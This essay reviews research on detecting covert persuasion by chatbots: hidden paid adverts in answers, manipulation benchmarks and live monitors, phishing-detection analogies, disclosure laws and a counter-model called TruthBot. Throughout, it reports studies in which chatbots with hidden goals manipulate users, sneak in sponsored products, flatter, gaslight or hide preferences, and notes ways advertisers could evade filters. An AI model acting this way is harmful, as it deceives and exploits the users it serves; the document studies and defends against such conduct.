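| Detector | Original adverts | Covert rational style | Covert rational style, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, token tagging | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 0.977 | 0.855 | 0.808 |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 0.938 | 0.709 | 0.627 |
| Random forest | 0.914 | 0.461 | 0.430 |

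The first two detectors use versions of the same small language model, ModernBERT, so most of the gap between them probably comes from the method. Even in its worst test, on covert emotional adverts written by newer models, the token tagger missed 22 of 1,904 adverts. The random forest is a much simpler program, a collection of decision trees that vote based on the words in a sentence. It had learned the vocabulary of the original adverts, and its recall fell by more than half when that vocabulary changed.

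Loud, emotional adverts were the easiest to catch, and most of the language-model detectors caught more of them than of the adverts they had trained on. The detectors did worst on adverts that briefly mention a product and give a relevant fact about it. If the fact is true, such an advert comes close to rational persuasion. The hidden payment still makes it manipulation, but the wording contains little that a filter could flag.

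False alarms also matter, because most answers will probably contain no advert. The ModernBERT tagger's precision of 0.995 on the original test implies about 10 false alarms on 4,316 answers without adverts, a rate of 0.2%. If one answer in 100 contained a hidden advert, about four in five of the tagger's alarms would still be correct. The random forest had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so only about one in seven of its alarms would be correct. Hidden adverts may be much more common in answers to shopping questions. *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) reports an analysis that found labelled text adverts on nearly a third of commercial queries in AI Mode, but nobody knows how common hidden ones are.

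Real false-alarm rates may be higher than these. The tests varied the adverts but reused the same advert-free answers, which came from the same search engines as the training data. A newer chatbot with a warmer or more enthusiastic style could set off many more false alarms, and the experiment could not have shown this.

The taggers were also less good at marking the exact words of an advert. ModernBERT found 82% of the labelled pieces (product names, advertisers and other advertising text) in the original adverts and 69% in covert rational adverts by newer models. One word too many or too few counted as a miss. Inexact marking matters little for a filter that puts a note beside the answer, but a filter that deletes adverts could remove useful advice or leave half a sentence behind.

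### Which detector fits on a phone

The random forest is well suited to filtering on the user's own device because it needs very little memory or battery. Heineking and colleagues suggest that it could still be useful on phones that cannot run language models, for adverts similar to those it was trained on. But advertisers could get most adverts past it just by changing the wording. It would also be a poor first stage for a filter that runs partly on the device and partly on a server, since the server would never check the 57% of covert adverts that the random forest missed.

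The best detector, ModernBERT, is fairly small. Its basic version has about 150 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than the classifier in *AI Watchdog*, and takes up about 300 megabytes, which recent phones and nearly all laptops can hold. The researchers are right that nobody can guarantee this for every phone. Still, most people can probably have a filter that is both private and accurate, at least for inserted adverts. Older phones remain a problem, and their owners may be among those least able to afford an advert-free subscription.

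### How much the synthetic adverts prove

Nobody has published a collection of real adverts from inside chatbot answers, so all of these detectors were trained on imitations. In both Webis collections, a search engine wrote a complete answer and a second model then added the advert, which can leave a noticeable break in the text. Schmidt and colleagues found that GPT-4 often introduced an unrelated product with "for those who", a phrase it used in 399 cases, and that the detectors had learned this pattern. A chatbot that planned its answer around the advertised product from the start would not leave such a break.

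The imitations also share the same structure, with a product, an advertiser and a few set qualities. Real campaigns could vary more. They might praise a type of product that only one company sells, or mention a brand over several turns of a conversation without recommending it.

The simulated advertisers were also fairly weak opponents. Heineking and colleagues asked for different styles and revised their instructions to reduce repeated phrases, but they did not use the detectors' results to improve the adverts. A real advertiser could download a popular filter, write a hundred versions of an advert and use the one the filter rates least suspicious. If each version had an independent 1% chance of escaping detection, at least one would escape 63% of the time. Versions of the same advert are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Still, the recall of 0.99 was measured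 against advertisers who never consult the detector, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch those who do. The filter's makers could, however, retrain it on the new styles, which the researchers did not try.

It is also unknown how well the undetected adverts would have sold their products. Heineking and colleagues did not measure persuasion. Salvi and colleagues did, but they did not test an automatic detector. Running the token tagger on the book conversations would be a useful next experiment. I expect it would do worse there than on the Webis adverts, because the persuading chatbot shaped its whole recommendation around the sponsored book instead of inserting a separate advert.

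### When bids shape the whole answer

Heineking and colleagues describe two ways to auction advertising in a chatbot's answer. In the first, advertisers bid for a place in the answer or for more prominence, and the chatbot writes the winning advert into the text, so there is some advertising text for a tagger to mark. In the second, which Dütting and colleagues proposed in 2024, advertisers bid to influence the choice of each word, which would spread promotion through the entire answer.

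A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Suppose a chatbot is about to name a washing machine, and without advertising it would pick brand A with a probability of 50%, brand B with 30% and brand C with 20%. The maker of brand B pays for influence, and its own model would pick B with a probability of 90%. If the auction gives the advertiser's model a quarter of the weight, a simple average makes the new probability of brand B:

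0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90% = 45%

The same thing happens at every later word, so the reasons given for the choice may shift too. Another design, by Soumalias and colleagues, limits how much the final answer can differ from what the unbiased model would have written. This partly protects the user but also makes the influence harder to notice.

In this example, a user who gets a recommendation for brand B cannot tell whether the payment caused it, because the unbiased model would have named B in 30% of cases anyway. No detector can tell from the name alone either. Heineking and colleagues expect token taggers to handle this kind of advertising better than sentence-pair detectors, but they have not tested this.

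The bias would be visible across many answers. Someone who knew the normal rate was 30% would need roughly 80 answers to detect a rise to 45% with reasonable confidence. One person rarely asks the same question 80 times, but a filter company or a consumer group could. Learning the normal rate is harder. An auditor could compare ChatGPT's free plan with a paid plan that carries no adverts, but the plans may differ in other ways, such as the model they use. Salvi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine the chatbot's instructions and behaviour directly, which no user-side filter can do.

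Within a single conversation, a filter can still check whether the comparison is fair. It can look for lopsided wording and missing facts, as with the Paris hotels, or put the same question to a model from another company. If it finds that brand C is cheaper, better rated and missing from the answer, it can report that without knowing whether anyone paid. But it has to decide which omissions are worth mentioning, since a shopper who wants a quiet machine may not care that a louder one costs less. The filter would need to know what the user is looking for, or list what is missing and let the user decide.

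## Recognising manipulation from the text of a conversation

Calling a message manipulative is a judgment about what the persuader is after, whether its methods are fair and how they affect the listener. People who read the same words can disagree on all of this, whereas whether someone paid for a recommendation is a fact that a contract could settle.

In an example from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026), a chatbot tells a user that they have averaged only 5.4 hours of sleep and links this to stress in their relationship. It recommends a new sleep medication that would cost them $15 and offers to book an online appointment in a gap in their calendar. The user might take this for advice from a thoughtful friend, or feel that a manipulative stranger has read their diary. Proof that the drug's maker had paid for the recommendation would favour the second reading, but a chatbot with nothing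 to sell could have written the same text.

### One sales message, several readings

Suppose the shopper with the small flat asks the store's bot which washing machine is quietest. The bot replies: "Great question, most people forget about noise. The £640 model is our quietest, so the baby should sleep through it. I'd hate for you to buy the cheaper one and regret it. I'll add the five-year cover too, since the motor works hardest on a fast spin."

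To classify this message, a filter can send it to a language model along with a list of definitions and ask which one fits. The classifier that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built works this way, with definitions of five dark patterns. Four of the five could apply here:

| Category and definition | Words that may fit | Why a reader might object |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: hollow flattery | "Great question" | It is ordinary politeness |
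| Anthropomorphization: a claim to feelings or lived experience | "I'd hate for you to..." | It is a figure of speech |
| Brand bias: an obvious imbalance between options | The cheaper machine gets half a sentence | The shopper asked only for the quietest |
| Sneaking: an unrequested topic, presented as if it followed naturally | The five-year cover | A good shop assistant would mention it |

The fifth category, harmful generation, includes stating false information as fact. It would apply if the £640 model were not the store's quietest, but the message doesn't show whether it is. Sneaking is probably the best label, because the bot adds the cover without asking. Two careful readers could still reasonably label the message differently.

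A narrower question leaves less room for disagreement. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) asked only whether a chatbot recommended a product and, if so, whether the user had requested a recommendation. They tested classifiers on 630 simulated conversations. GPT-4 chose the right label 65% of the time from definitions alone and 86% when also given one example of each label. A program of about 400 megabytes, small enough for many phones, reached 79%. GPT-4's improvement with just three examples suggests that much of the difficulty lies in explaining how the labels differ. But the scheme gives each conversation a single label, so it cannot fully describe the washing-machine chat, which contains both a recommendation the shopper requested and one they did not.

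The user's own opinion can't settle these cases either. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people a manipulative and a neutral reply in each of eleven scenarios. The participants readily noticed false claims of authority and intrusions on privacy. They often saw flattery, politeness and wordiness as normal chatbot behaviour, and a minority accepted or even preferred manipulative replies that they found comforting or entertaining. A filter that flags flattery for someone who enjoys it goes against that person's preference, even if it serves their interest.

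### What the labelled collections measure

Researchers train and test classifiers on collections of conversations that people have labelled, so the results depend on how far those people agree. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each flag 20 of the same 100 messages. If they picked at random, they would agree on about 68, mostly ones that neither flagged. If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

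*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first collections of dialogues labelled for manipulation, with 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Three students read each dialogue and decided whether it was manipulative. If so, they also chose the techniques used from a list of 11, which includes feigning innocence and playing the victim, and the weaknesses exploited from a list of five. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative had a kappa of 0.60, which the researchers call moderate and expected for such a subjective judgment.

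The best model reached 76.8% accuracy on the dialogues that all three students labelled the same way. This was only about eight points better than a program that always answered "manipulative", which would have scored about 69% because that share of the dialogues was manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo, given no examples, scored 66%. It wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, and the researchers noticed that it tended to mistake swearing for manipulation. It did worse at naming the technique, with fewer than a third of its answers matching the students' labels.

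A less formal check was closer to how a filter would be used. While looking for suitable dialogues, the team ran GPT-4 Turbo over the whole film archive, where manipulation is rarer, and examined 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged. Only 464 were manipulative, a precision of 34%.

These models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably do better. Films are also a poor substitute for sales chats, because a store's bot seldom shouts or threatens. Later collections use more natural speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses dialogue from reality shows, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos. In both, however, the manipulators are people rather than AI systems.

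In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write conversations in which a chatbot advises a simulated user. Seven annotators reviewed 553 of them. Annotators judged 84% of the conversations manipulative when the instructions named one of seven manipulative tactics, 75% when the instructions told the chatbot to be persuasive without mentioning manipulation, and 10% when they only told it to be helpful.

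The last figure could mean that models use manipulation whenever they try to persuade, or that readers call any hard sell manipulative. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative at all (0.61 on a measure similar to kappa), but less well on the individual tactics (0.17 to 0.59). They found gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own memory or judgment, in 56% of the merely persuasive conversations. That percentage is uncertain because gaslighting was one of two tactics that Contro and colleagues single out for weak agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best classifier overall, and a much smaller trained program performed comparably, but the researchers considered neither reliable enough for real-world use.

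*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these benchmarks, had 13 models each talk to a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios. In each scenario, the model had a hidden instruction to pursue some goal. GPT-4o scored each of the 13,000 conversations from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, and after adjustment for each annotator's scoring habits, the correlation with GPT-4o's scores was 0.46.

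The researchers take this as strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable. That seems generous, since a correlation of 0.46 means the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. Under its instructions, the judge also had to count even one unnecessary sympathetic sentence as weak manipulation if the model had planned it. This rule may be sensible for comparing models, but a filter that followed it would constantly interrupt its user.

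None of these collections records whether real people were influenced. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) supplies this information from a study of 1,035 people in the US and UK. It also introduces a taxonomy called PUPPET, which identifies manipulation by how well the influence conceals its aim, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets the individual. The taxonomy treats whether the influence is wrong as a separate question, since a hidden aim can be benevolent.

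In the study, participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the group, the model secretly pursued a harmful goal (such as promoting high-risk investments), secretly pursued a beneficial one, or had no hidden goal. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Collection | Material | What the labels record | Best result |
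|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip, Wang and colleagues | 4,000 film dialogues | Manipulation, 11 techniques, 5 vulnerabilities | 76.8% accuracy |
| ChatbotManip, Contro and colleagues | 553 simulated chats | Manipulation, 7 tactics | Gemini 2.5 Pro, not yet reliable enough |
| CogManip, Yue and colleagues | 13,000 simulated chats | Strength of 15 strategies | 0.46 correlation between AI and human scores |
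| PUPPET, Shen and colleagues | 1,035 chats with real people | Hidden goal, change in belief | 0.46 correlation between predicted and actual change |

### Why two classifier tests disagree

Two teams that built live monitors in 2026 tested whether a language model could recognise the tactics, and got very different results.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared nine open-weight models on 90 chatbot replies from their scripted conversations. The best, Llama-3.3-70B, matched the script on 92% of the replies and detected 93% of the scripted dark patterns with 85% precision. During the trial with 150 participants, its agreement with the script fell to about 80%. Some of the drop was predictable, because the top score among nine models on a small test usually overstates that model's accuracy a little. Real participants probably also took the conversations in directions that the test runs had not.

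Most of the errors in the trial were false alarms. Judging by the published averages, the classifier flagged about a quarter of the replies scripted to be harmless, and about a third of its alarms were wrong by the script's standard. The script was an imperfect standard because GPT-4o generated its own wording. But when two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 replies without seeing the script, each found a dark pattern in only 2% of those scripted to be harmless. Most of the classifier's alarms on such replies were therefore probably mistakes.

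The other test was a pilot for DISARM, an interface that shows users which tactic a chatbot is using on them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) adapted the team's chatbot from the PUPPET study and let it choose among 17 tactics. Two of the authors independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same replies. The model's agreement with the authors was barely better than chance.

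| | AI Watchdog | DISARM pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot did | Used five dark patterns at fixed points | Chose among 17 tactics as it went |
| Kappa between two human readers | 0.78 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Kappa between classifier and reference | About 0.59 in use, calculated from the published averages | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Reference | The script | The human labels |

Most of the gap probably comes from how obvious the tactics were. AI Watchdog's classifier defined brand bias as "multiple sentences for one option, one sentence for the other", which almost exactly matches the script's instructions for presenting the two Paris hotels. The DISARM chatbot, by contrast, used at most one tactic per reply, used each tactic at most three times, and backed off when the user resisted.

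The same pattern appears within AI Watchdog. Both human readers recognised all 12 sampled cases of harmful advice, but one recognised five of the eight cases of sneaking and the other recognised seven. Manipulation is easier to recognise in the replies that companion apps give when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that 37% of 1,000 such replies from five apps were manipulative, for example telling the user that they were leaving too soon or neglecting the chatbot.

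In that 2025 study, two raters agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients of 0.91 or higher for every app. A filter could start with blatant tactics like these, because its makers can at least be sure what they want it to catch.

The low human agreement in the DISARM pilot limits how well any classifier could have scored. But the two authors agreed with each other far more than the model agreed with them, so low human agreement doesn't explain a result near zero. The pilot was small, and Smith and colleagues did not pursue the classifier further. A better prompt or a model trained for the task might score much higher.

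In the user trial of DISARM, the researchers had the chatbot write down its tactic and hidden goal before each reply, and DISARM based its warnings on that plan. The trial therefore tests how people respond to well-informed warnings, not whether a filter could produce them. A filter will not have access to the plans of a store's chatbot, and the researchers describe a reliable classifier that works from text alone as an open problem.

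### What the text does not contain

Some evidence of manipulation is outside the conversation, most clearly when a model has a hidden goal, so better filter models would not remove every difficulty. The judge in CogManip received each model's private reasoning as well as its replies, and its rules relied on both. For example, it could identify a fabrication when a reply stated as certain something the reasoning gave no basis for. One of the three most common strategies was to hide a preference behind a neutral manner, which by design leaves little trace in the reply. A user-side filter that receives only the replies would probably miss much of what that judge detected.

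Selective evidence is also hard to detect from the text alone. Suppose a sales bot correctly describes an appliance's noise and energy rating but leaves out its poor repair record. It could write the same message about an appliance with an excellent record. The filter can't tell the two cases apart by reading the message, so it has to look up the repair record.

A persuader can also steer a user gradually over many turns. The bot might ask what matters most to the shopper, learn that it is reliability, and then mention the cheaper machines only when discussing breakdowns. Each reply would be defensible on its own. Yue and colleagues found that models in their simulated conversations tended to blur definitions and agree with the user early on, invent facts and authorities in the middle, and encourage dependence or apply emotional pressure towards the end. Those conversations lasted only four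 turns, and another language model played the user, so real persuaders may follow a different order.

AI Watchdog's classifier judged one exchange at a time and would probably miss this kind of steering. A filter could instead read the whole conversation and keep a tally, noting for example that the bot mentioned the cheaper machines five times and criticised them each time. This takes more computing power, and if the model runs on a server, the filter has to send it everything the user has said. But the user can check a tally more easily than a verdict of "manipulative".

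### Predicting belief change instead

Since readers disagree about tactics, a filter might instead try to predict how much a conversation will change its user's beliefs. Shen and colleagues first tested whether existing detectors do this. They had GPT-4o apply the prompts from earlier detection research to all 1,035 conversations and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved in either direction. Scores from the MentalManip prompt had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of that change. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation, at 0.14. A filter that identifies tactics correctly could therefore still warn about messages that have no effect and miss subtle ones that change the user's beliefs.

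The researchers then gave four models the conversation, the belief in question and the participant's initial rating, and asked them to predict the change directly. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the detectors achieved, but the predictions were still off by 14 to 17 points on average. GPT-4o, the best model, had an error of 20 points on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Always guessing the average change would have given an error of about 22 on the same measure, so GPT-4o was only about a tenth better.

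Adding each participant's demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models. A filter may therefore gain little from profiling its user, which is good for privacy. However, it would still need the user's prior beliefs as input, and few people will rate their opinions before starting a chat with a store.

Even a perfect predictor of persuasion would be a poor basis for warnings, because good arguments change minds too. The fact-heavy AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested changed people's opinions substantially. A filter that treated this as an attack would protect its user's existing opinions whether or not they were right. It would restrict what the user could be persuaded of, which judging only the persuader's methods was meant to avoid.

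Prediction could still help a filter decide when to interrupt. The filter would look for a specific tactic, such as an invented deadline or insurance that nobody asked for, and warn the user only if the message also seemed likely to have a large effect. This could reduce warnings without treating a change of mind as a problem in itself. Shen and colleagues did not test this, and with errors of this size, the filter would often misjudge which tactics were worth a warning.

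## Checking the sender and the facts: what phishing detection shows

In phishing, a criminal poses as a bank, shop or employer to obtain a password or payment. The wording of a phishing email often proves little, because real banks also email customers about expired cards. Detectors therefore rely heavily on other evidence, such as who owns the web address behind a link. This approach is attractive for a filter against AI persuasion because there is a definite answer to whether an address belongs to a bank, but often not to whether a compliment is manipulative.

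### How phishing detectors work

The oldest method is a list of known bad addresses. Google's Safe Browsing service searches the web for harmful sites and adds them to its lists, and Chrome checks the sites a user visits against those lists, as Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome* explains. In its standard mode, Chrome used to keep a copy of the list on the device and refresh it every 30 to 60 minutes. But the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, according to 9to5Google, so many were gone before the next refresh. Google has since moved the check to its servers, but it can still catch only sites that Safe Browsing has already found.

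A site that is too new to be on any list may still look suspicious because of its age. If a site claims to be a bank but its web address is nine days old, it is probably fake. But an honest shop that opened last week also has a new address, so age can only be one clue among several.

For email, three standards help the receiving server check the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign:

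- SPF: the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM: the sending server adds a digital signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC: the domain in the visible "From" line must match one that passed SPF or DKIM, and its owner publishes what receivers should do with mail that fails.

Together these three standards can stop a criminal from sending mail that appears to come from `yourbank.example`, but not from registering `yourbank-help.example` and setting up all three correctly for that address.

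Detectors of brand impersonation look for such imitations. Phishpedia, for example, finds the logo in a screenshot of a page and compares it with a list of brands. It flags a PayPal logo on a site that doesn't belong to PayPal, but misses imitations of brands that are not on its list. A large language model has learned about far more brands in training, so newer detectors give one the page's address, screenshot and code and ask whether the page is phishing. According to *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025), such detectors look mainly at the language, links and sender when they check emails and text messages.

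### How accurate they are

In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) compared the two approaches on 19,131 phishing sites from 2024 and one legitimate site for each of 243 brands. The language models could also answer "uncertain".

| Detector | Phishing sites caught | Legitimate sites flagged | Legitimate sites marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
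| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Phishpedia, extended brand list | 43.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| PhishIntention, extended brand list | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0% |

The language models caught more than twice as many phishing sites as the brand-matching programs, even though the researchers had added 190 brands to those programs' lists. Most of the language models' false alarms were on legitimate pages that asked for personal data, as login pages do. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate of 2.9% would still mean mostly false alarms in everyday browsing, because almost all the pages a person opens are legitimate. If one page in 1,000 were phishing, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct, even if it raised none when uncertain.

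Email tests show a similar problem. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 caught 89% to 100% of English phishing emails, but only 18% to 67% of the emails they flagged were phishing. The percentages correspond to only nine phishing emails and 170 harmless ones. All three models raised more false alarms in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi than in English.

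AI writing has removed some of the old clues to phishing. Poor grammar and spelling used to make phishing emails easy to spot, according to *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025). *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites research in which AI-written phishing worked about as well as human-written phishing, and nearly 10% of recipients gave away their login details.

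Detectors can still catch much AI-written phishing. The same paper cites one trained only on older phishing and harmless mail that had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 91% on 333 AI-written emails aimed at particular people. Another identified 98.96% of AI-written phishing emails. Programs that match logos may struggle more with AI-made websites. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a recognisable brand logo on only 18.2% of the AI-made phishing pages they tested, compared with 42.2% of pages from ready-made kits that criminals had used in real attacks.

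Better writing doesn't help a criminal pass checks on the sender, such as whether the email's domain was registered only days ago.

### What Google's scam detectors analyse

Google uses AI to detect scams for users of Enhanced Protection, Chrome's stronger security mode, which more than a billion people had turned on by 2025, according to Google's *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection*. In October 2026, Google announced that a Gemini model on its servers now analyses suspicious pages for these users, as described in *Google Chrome latest defenses against evolving web scams*. Previously, a model on the user's device did this, but only on some devices and only for fake technical support. The server model identifies the page's purpose and the brand it represents, and estimates how likely the page is to be a scam. Safe Browsing then combines these results with the site's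 reputation and other signals.

Chrome sends a page's text to the server only if the site already shows strong signs of a scam, and Google promises not to keep the text or train models on it. Both practices protect privacy, and the first should also improve precision. Suppose simple checks narrow 1,000 pages down to ten, including the only phishing page. The share of phishing pages among those the language model checks rises from 0.1% to 10%, and with GPT-4.1's error rates from Ji and Kim's test, precision rises from 3% to 78%. The real gain would be smaller, because the harmless pages that get through the first stage look more like scams than most harmless pages do. A persuasion filter that sends only suspicious passages to a server should gain precision in the same way.

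Chrome also has a new, milder warning for pages that resemble known malicious sites but that Google is less certain about. Known malicious sites still get a full-page red warning. Google expects the milder design to let it show more warnings, but it hasn't published an error rate. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, notes that Google also left out the thresholds, the expected number of warnings and how it would review a mistake. Rijo suggests that an ordinary sales page with a countdown timer could superficially resemble a scam.

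Google says that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer than standard protection, a figure that Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*, reports is based on the average number of warnings people see in each mode. By that measure, a detector that warned about every page would score highest. Google (2022) had earlier made a more modest claim about the harm itself, that Enhanced Protection users were phished 20% to 35% less often.

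Google applies similar technology to live calls on Android phones. Google's *Use Scam Detection* describes a feature for Pixel phones that warns the user by sound, vibration and a notification when a call is probably a scam. The phone does all the analysis itself and stores no audio or transcript. Users have to turn the feature on, and it beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes so everyone on the call knows it is running. A caller who wants payment in gift cards to complete a delivery triggers a warning, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* adds that the feature is never active on calls with the user's contacts and is coming to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the US.

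Google concedes on the help page that Scam Detection is "not 100% accurate", but none of these pages gives the share of scams it catches, its false-alarm rate, or how often people hang up on their real bank after a warning. Google's evidence that it works includes a survey of people who used the test version and the story of a Californian IT worker who hung up on a fake bank employee after a warning. Google also counts more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, a total that would include any false alarms.

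Another Android feature checks who is calling instead of judging the conversation. When a call seems to come from a participating bank, the phone can check with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling, and can end the call if it isn't, according to VPNCentral's *Google Adds New AI-Powered Android Protections Against Scams, Malware, and Theft*. This should be far more reliable than analysing the caller's words, but it works only with banks that take part.

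### How people respond to phishing warnings

A correct verdict helps only if people act on it, and early research found that this depends heavily on how the warning appears. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, had 60 people shop online and then sent them simulated phishing emails. Almost all fell for at least one. When the browser interrupted participants with a warning they had to respond to, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded a passive warning, which did not block the page.

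Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured real behaviour across more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 9% of Firefox's phishing warnings and 18% of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which often come from harmless mistakes by a site's owner. People may have learned to ignore those warnings because false alarms were frequent. The design probably mattered too, because users clicked through only 33% of Firefox's certificate warnings, which were harder to dismiss.

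Repetition alone also weakens a warning, an effect called habituation. Anderson, Vance and colleagues reported in 2015 that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people in a scanner saw the same security warning. Warnings that varied in appearance held attention better.

These browsers are long out of date, but later work also supports warnings that make people stop and look. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested small tasks that people had to complete before opening a link, such as retyping the site's domain name. The tasks significantly reduced successful phishing in a study of 2,673 people. According to 9to5Google (2024), Google redesigned its download warnings and separated "suspicious" files from "dangerous" ones, then found that people bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them faster. The report gives no figures.

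Choosing when to warn may also help. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a three-month field study from 2021 in which Abbasi and colleagues used a model of users' susceptibility to guide warnings for 1,218 employees. The warnings led to three to six times fewer transactions with phishing sites than in the comparison groups. A persuasion filter could also save its warnings for when its user is most at risk, but it would need to learn its user's weak points, and that information would also be useful to a persuader.

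Blocking works against phishing, but that doesn't mean a persuasion filter should block messages. Nobody wants to visit a fake bank, so users lose little when a full-page warning correctly stops them, whereas a shopper may still want the washing machine after learning that the sales bot exaggerated. A live monitor's note beside the chat is closer to the passive warning that nearly everyone ignored in 2008, although a note about a specific false claim gives the shopper more to act on.

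### Finding out who runs the bot and who pays

Checks on the sender carry over most easily from phishing detection to persuasion. A filter can confirm that a sales chat runs on the store's own website, look the company up in a business register and report how long it has existed. *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams* (Courington, 2026) gives Google's advice to verify who is behind an advert, and software could do this for the user every time. The same lookup might reveal that an "independent" comparison site belongs to one of the companies it compares. A store could also confirm that a chatbot is its own, as a bank's app confirms that a call is from the bank. Private commission agreements are harder to find, so a filter shouldn't report that nobody paid just because it found no record of payment.

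Disclosure laws make some of this information easier to get. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label adverts and to show on whose behalf each one appears and who paid for it. This rule covers platforms that distribute other people's material, so it is less clear how it applies to promotion inside a chatbot's own answer. A separate EU regulation has required political adverts to name their sponsors since October 2025. EU consumer law also prohibits disguising paid promotion as editorial content and inventing a deadline to rush a purchase.

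California's main bot law is narrower. Since 2019 it has prohibited using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot complies if it clearly discloses that it is one. A newer law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could mistake them for a human, but it excludes bots used only for customer service. Neither law requires disclosure of who pays for a bot's recommendations, though general advertising law restricts deceptive promotion.

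A filter can help with these laws by putting a disclosure where the user will notice it, or by pointing out that one is missing. However, a dishonest company can leave the disclosure out, and a company that follows every rule may still argue unfairly. Knowing about a payment also doesn't necessarily change people's minds, as the sponsored-book experiment showed.

### Checking the claims

To check facts, a filter has to split a message into claims and compare each one with a source that the persuader doesn't control. This suits claims about prices, energy ratings and hospital waiting times much better than claims like "our customers love it".

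Even a small error rate adds up when a filter checks many claims. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Suppose a filter wrongly disputes 2% of true claims, and its errors are independent. If all 37 claims in a conversation are true, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁷, or about 53%. A filter would do better to check only the few claims that matter most to the decision, such as the price and the deadline, and to show its source so the user can spot a mistake.

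### Asking an independent model

Even perfect fact-checking cannot reveal facts that the persuader leaves out. Chandler's *TruthBot* proposes supplying them through a separate model that answers the same question. This model is instructed to present the strongest evidence on all sides, explain where experts agree and mention important evidence the user might otherwise miss. The user gets both answers. Another model, the Manipulation Guesser, can compare them for omissions, exaggeration and loaded language, and estimate whether the first chatbot was manipulative.

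Chandler tested this in 18,000 simulated conversations about 15 statements, using six combinations of models. Language models also played the users. Each user began with a belief of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and reported a new one after three turns. The manipulative chatbot argued for whichever position had less evidence, and on average it moved the simulated users 19 to 27 points in that direction. TruthBot cut the effect by 30% to 71% in five of the combinations. In the sixth, the users moved towards the position with more evidence instead.

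The results behind these averages differ greatly between topics. The table gives Chandler's results for one combination of models. Positive numbers mean beliefs moved towards the position Chandler considered better supported.

| Statement | Manipulative chatbot alone | With TruthBot |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccination is safe and beneficial | −2.0 | +31.5 |
| Fluoride in drinking water is safe at recommended levels | −29.4 | +20.1 |
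| Red meat increases cancer risk | −28.9 | −18.6 |
| 5G towers cause significant health problems | −34.4 | −32.5 |
| Economic sanctions change a country's behaviour | −34.7 | −34.5 |

Chandler concludes that TruthBot works best where the scientific consensus is clear. The 5G result doesn't fit this, because TruthBot hardly helped there even though the evidence is also fairly clear. Simulated users may react quite differently from people, who have prior opinions and may not read a second answer.

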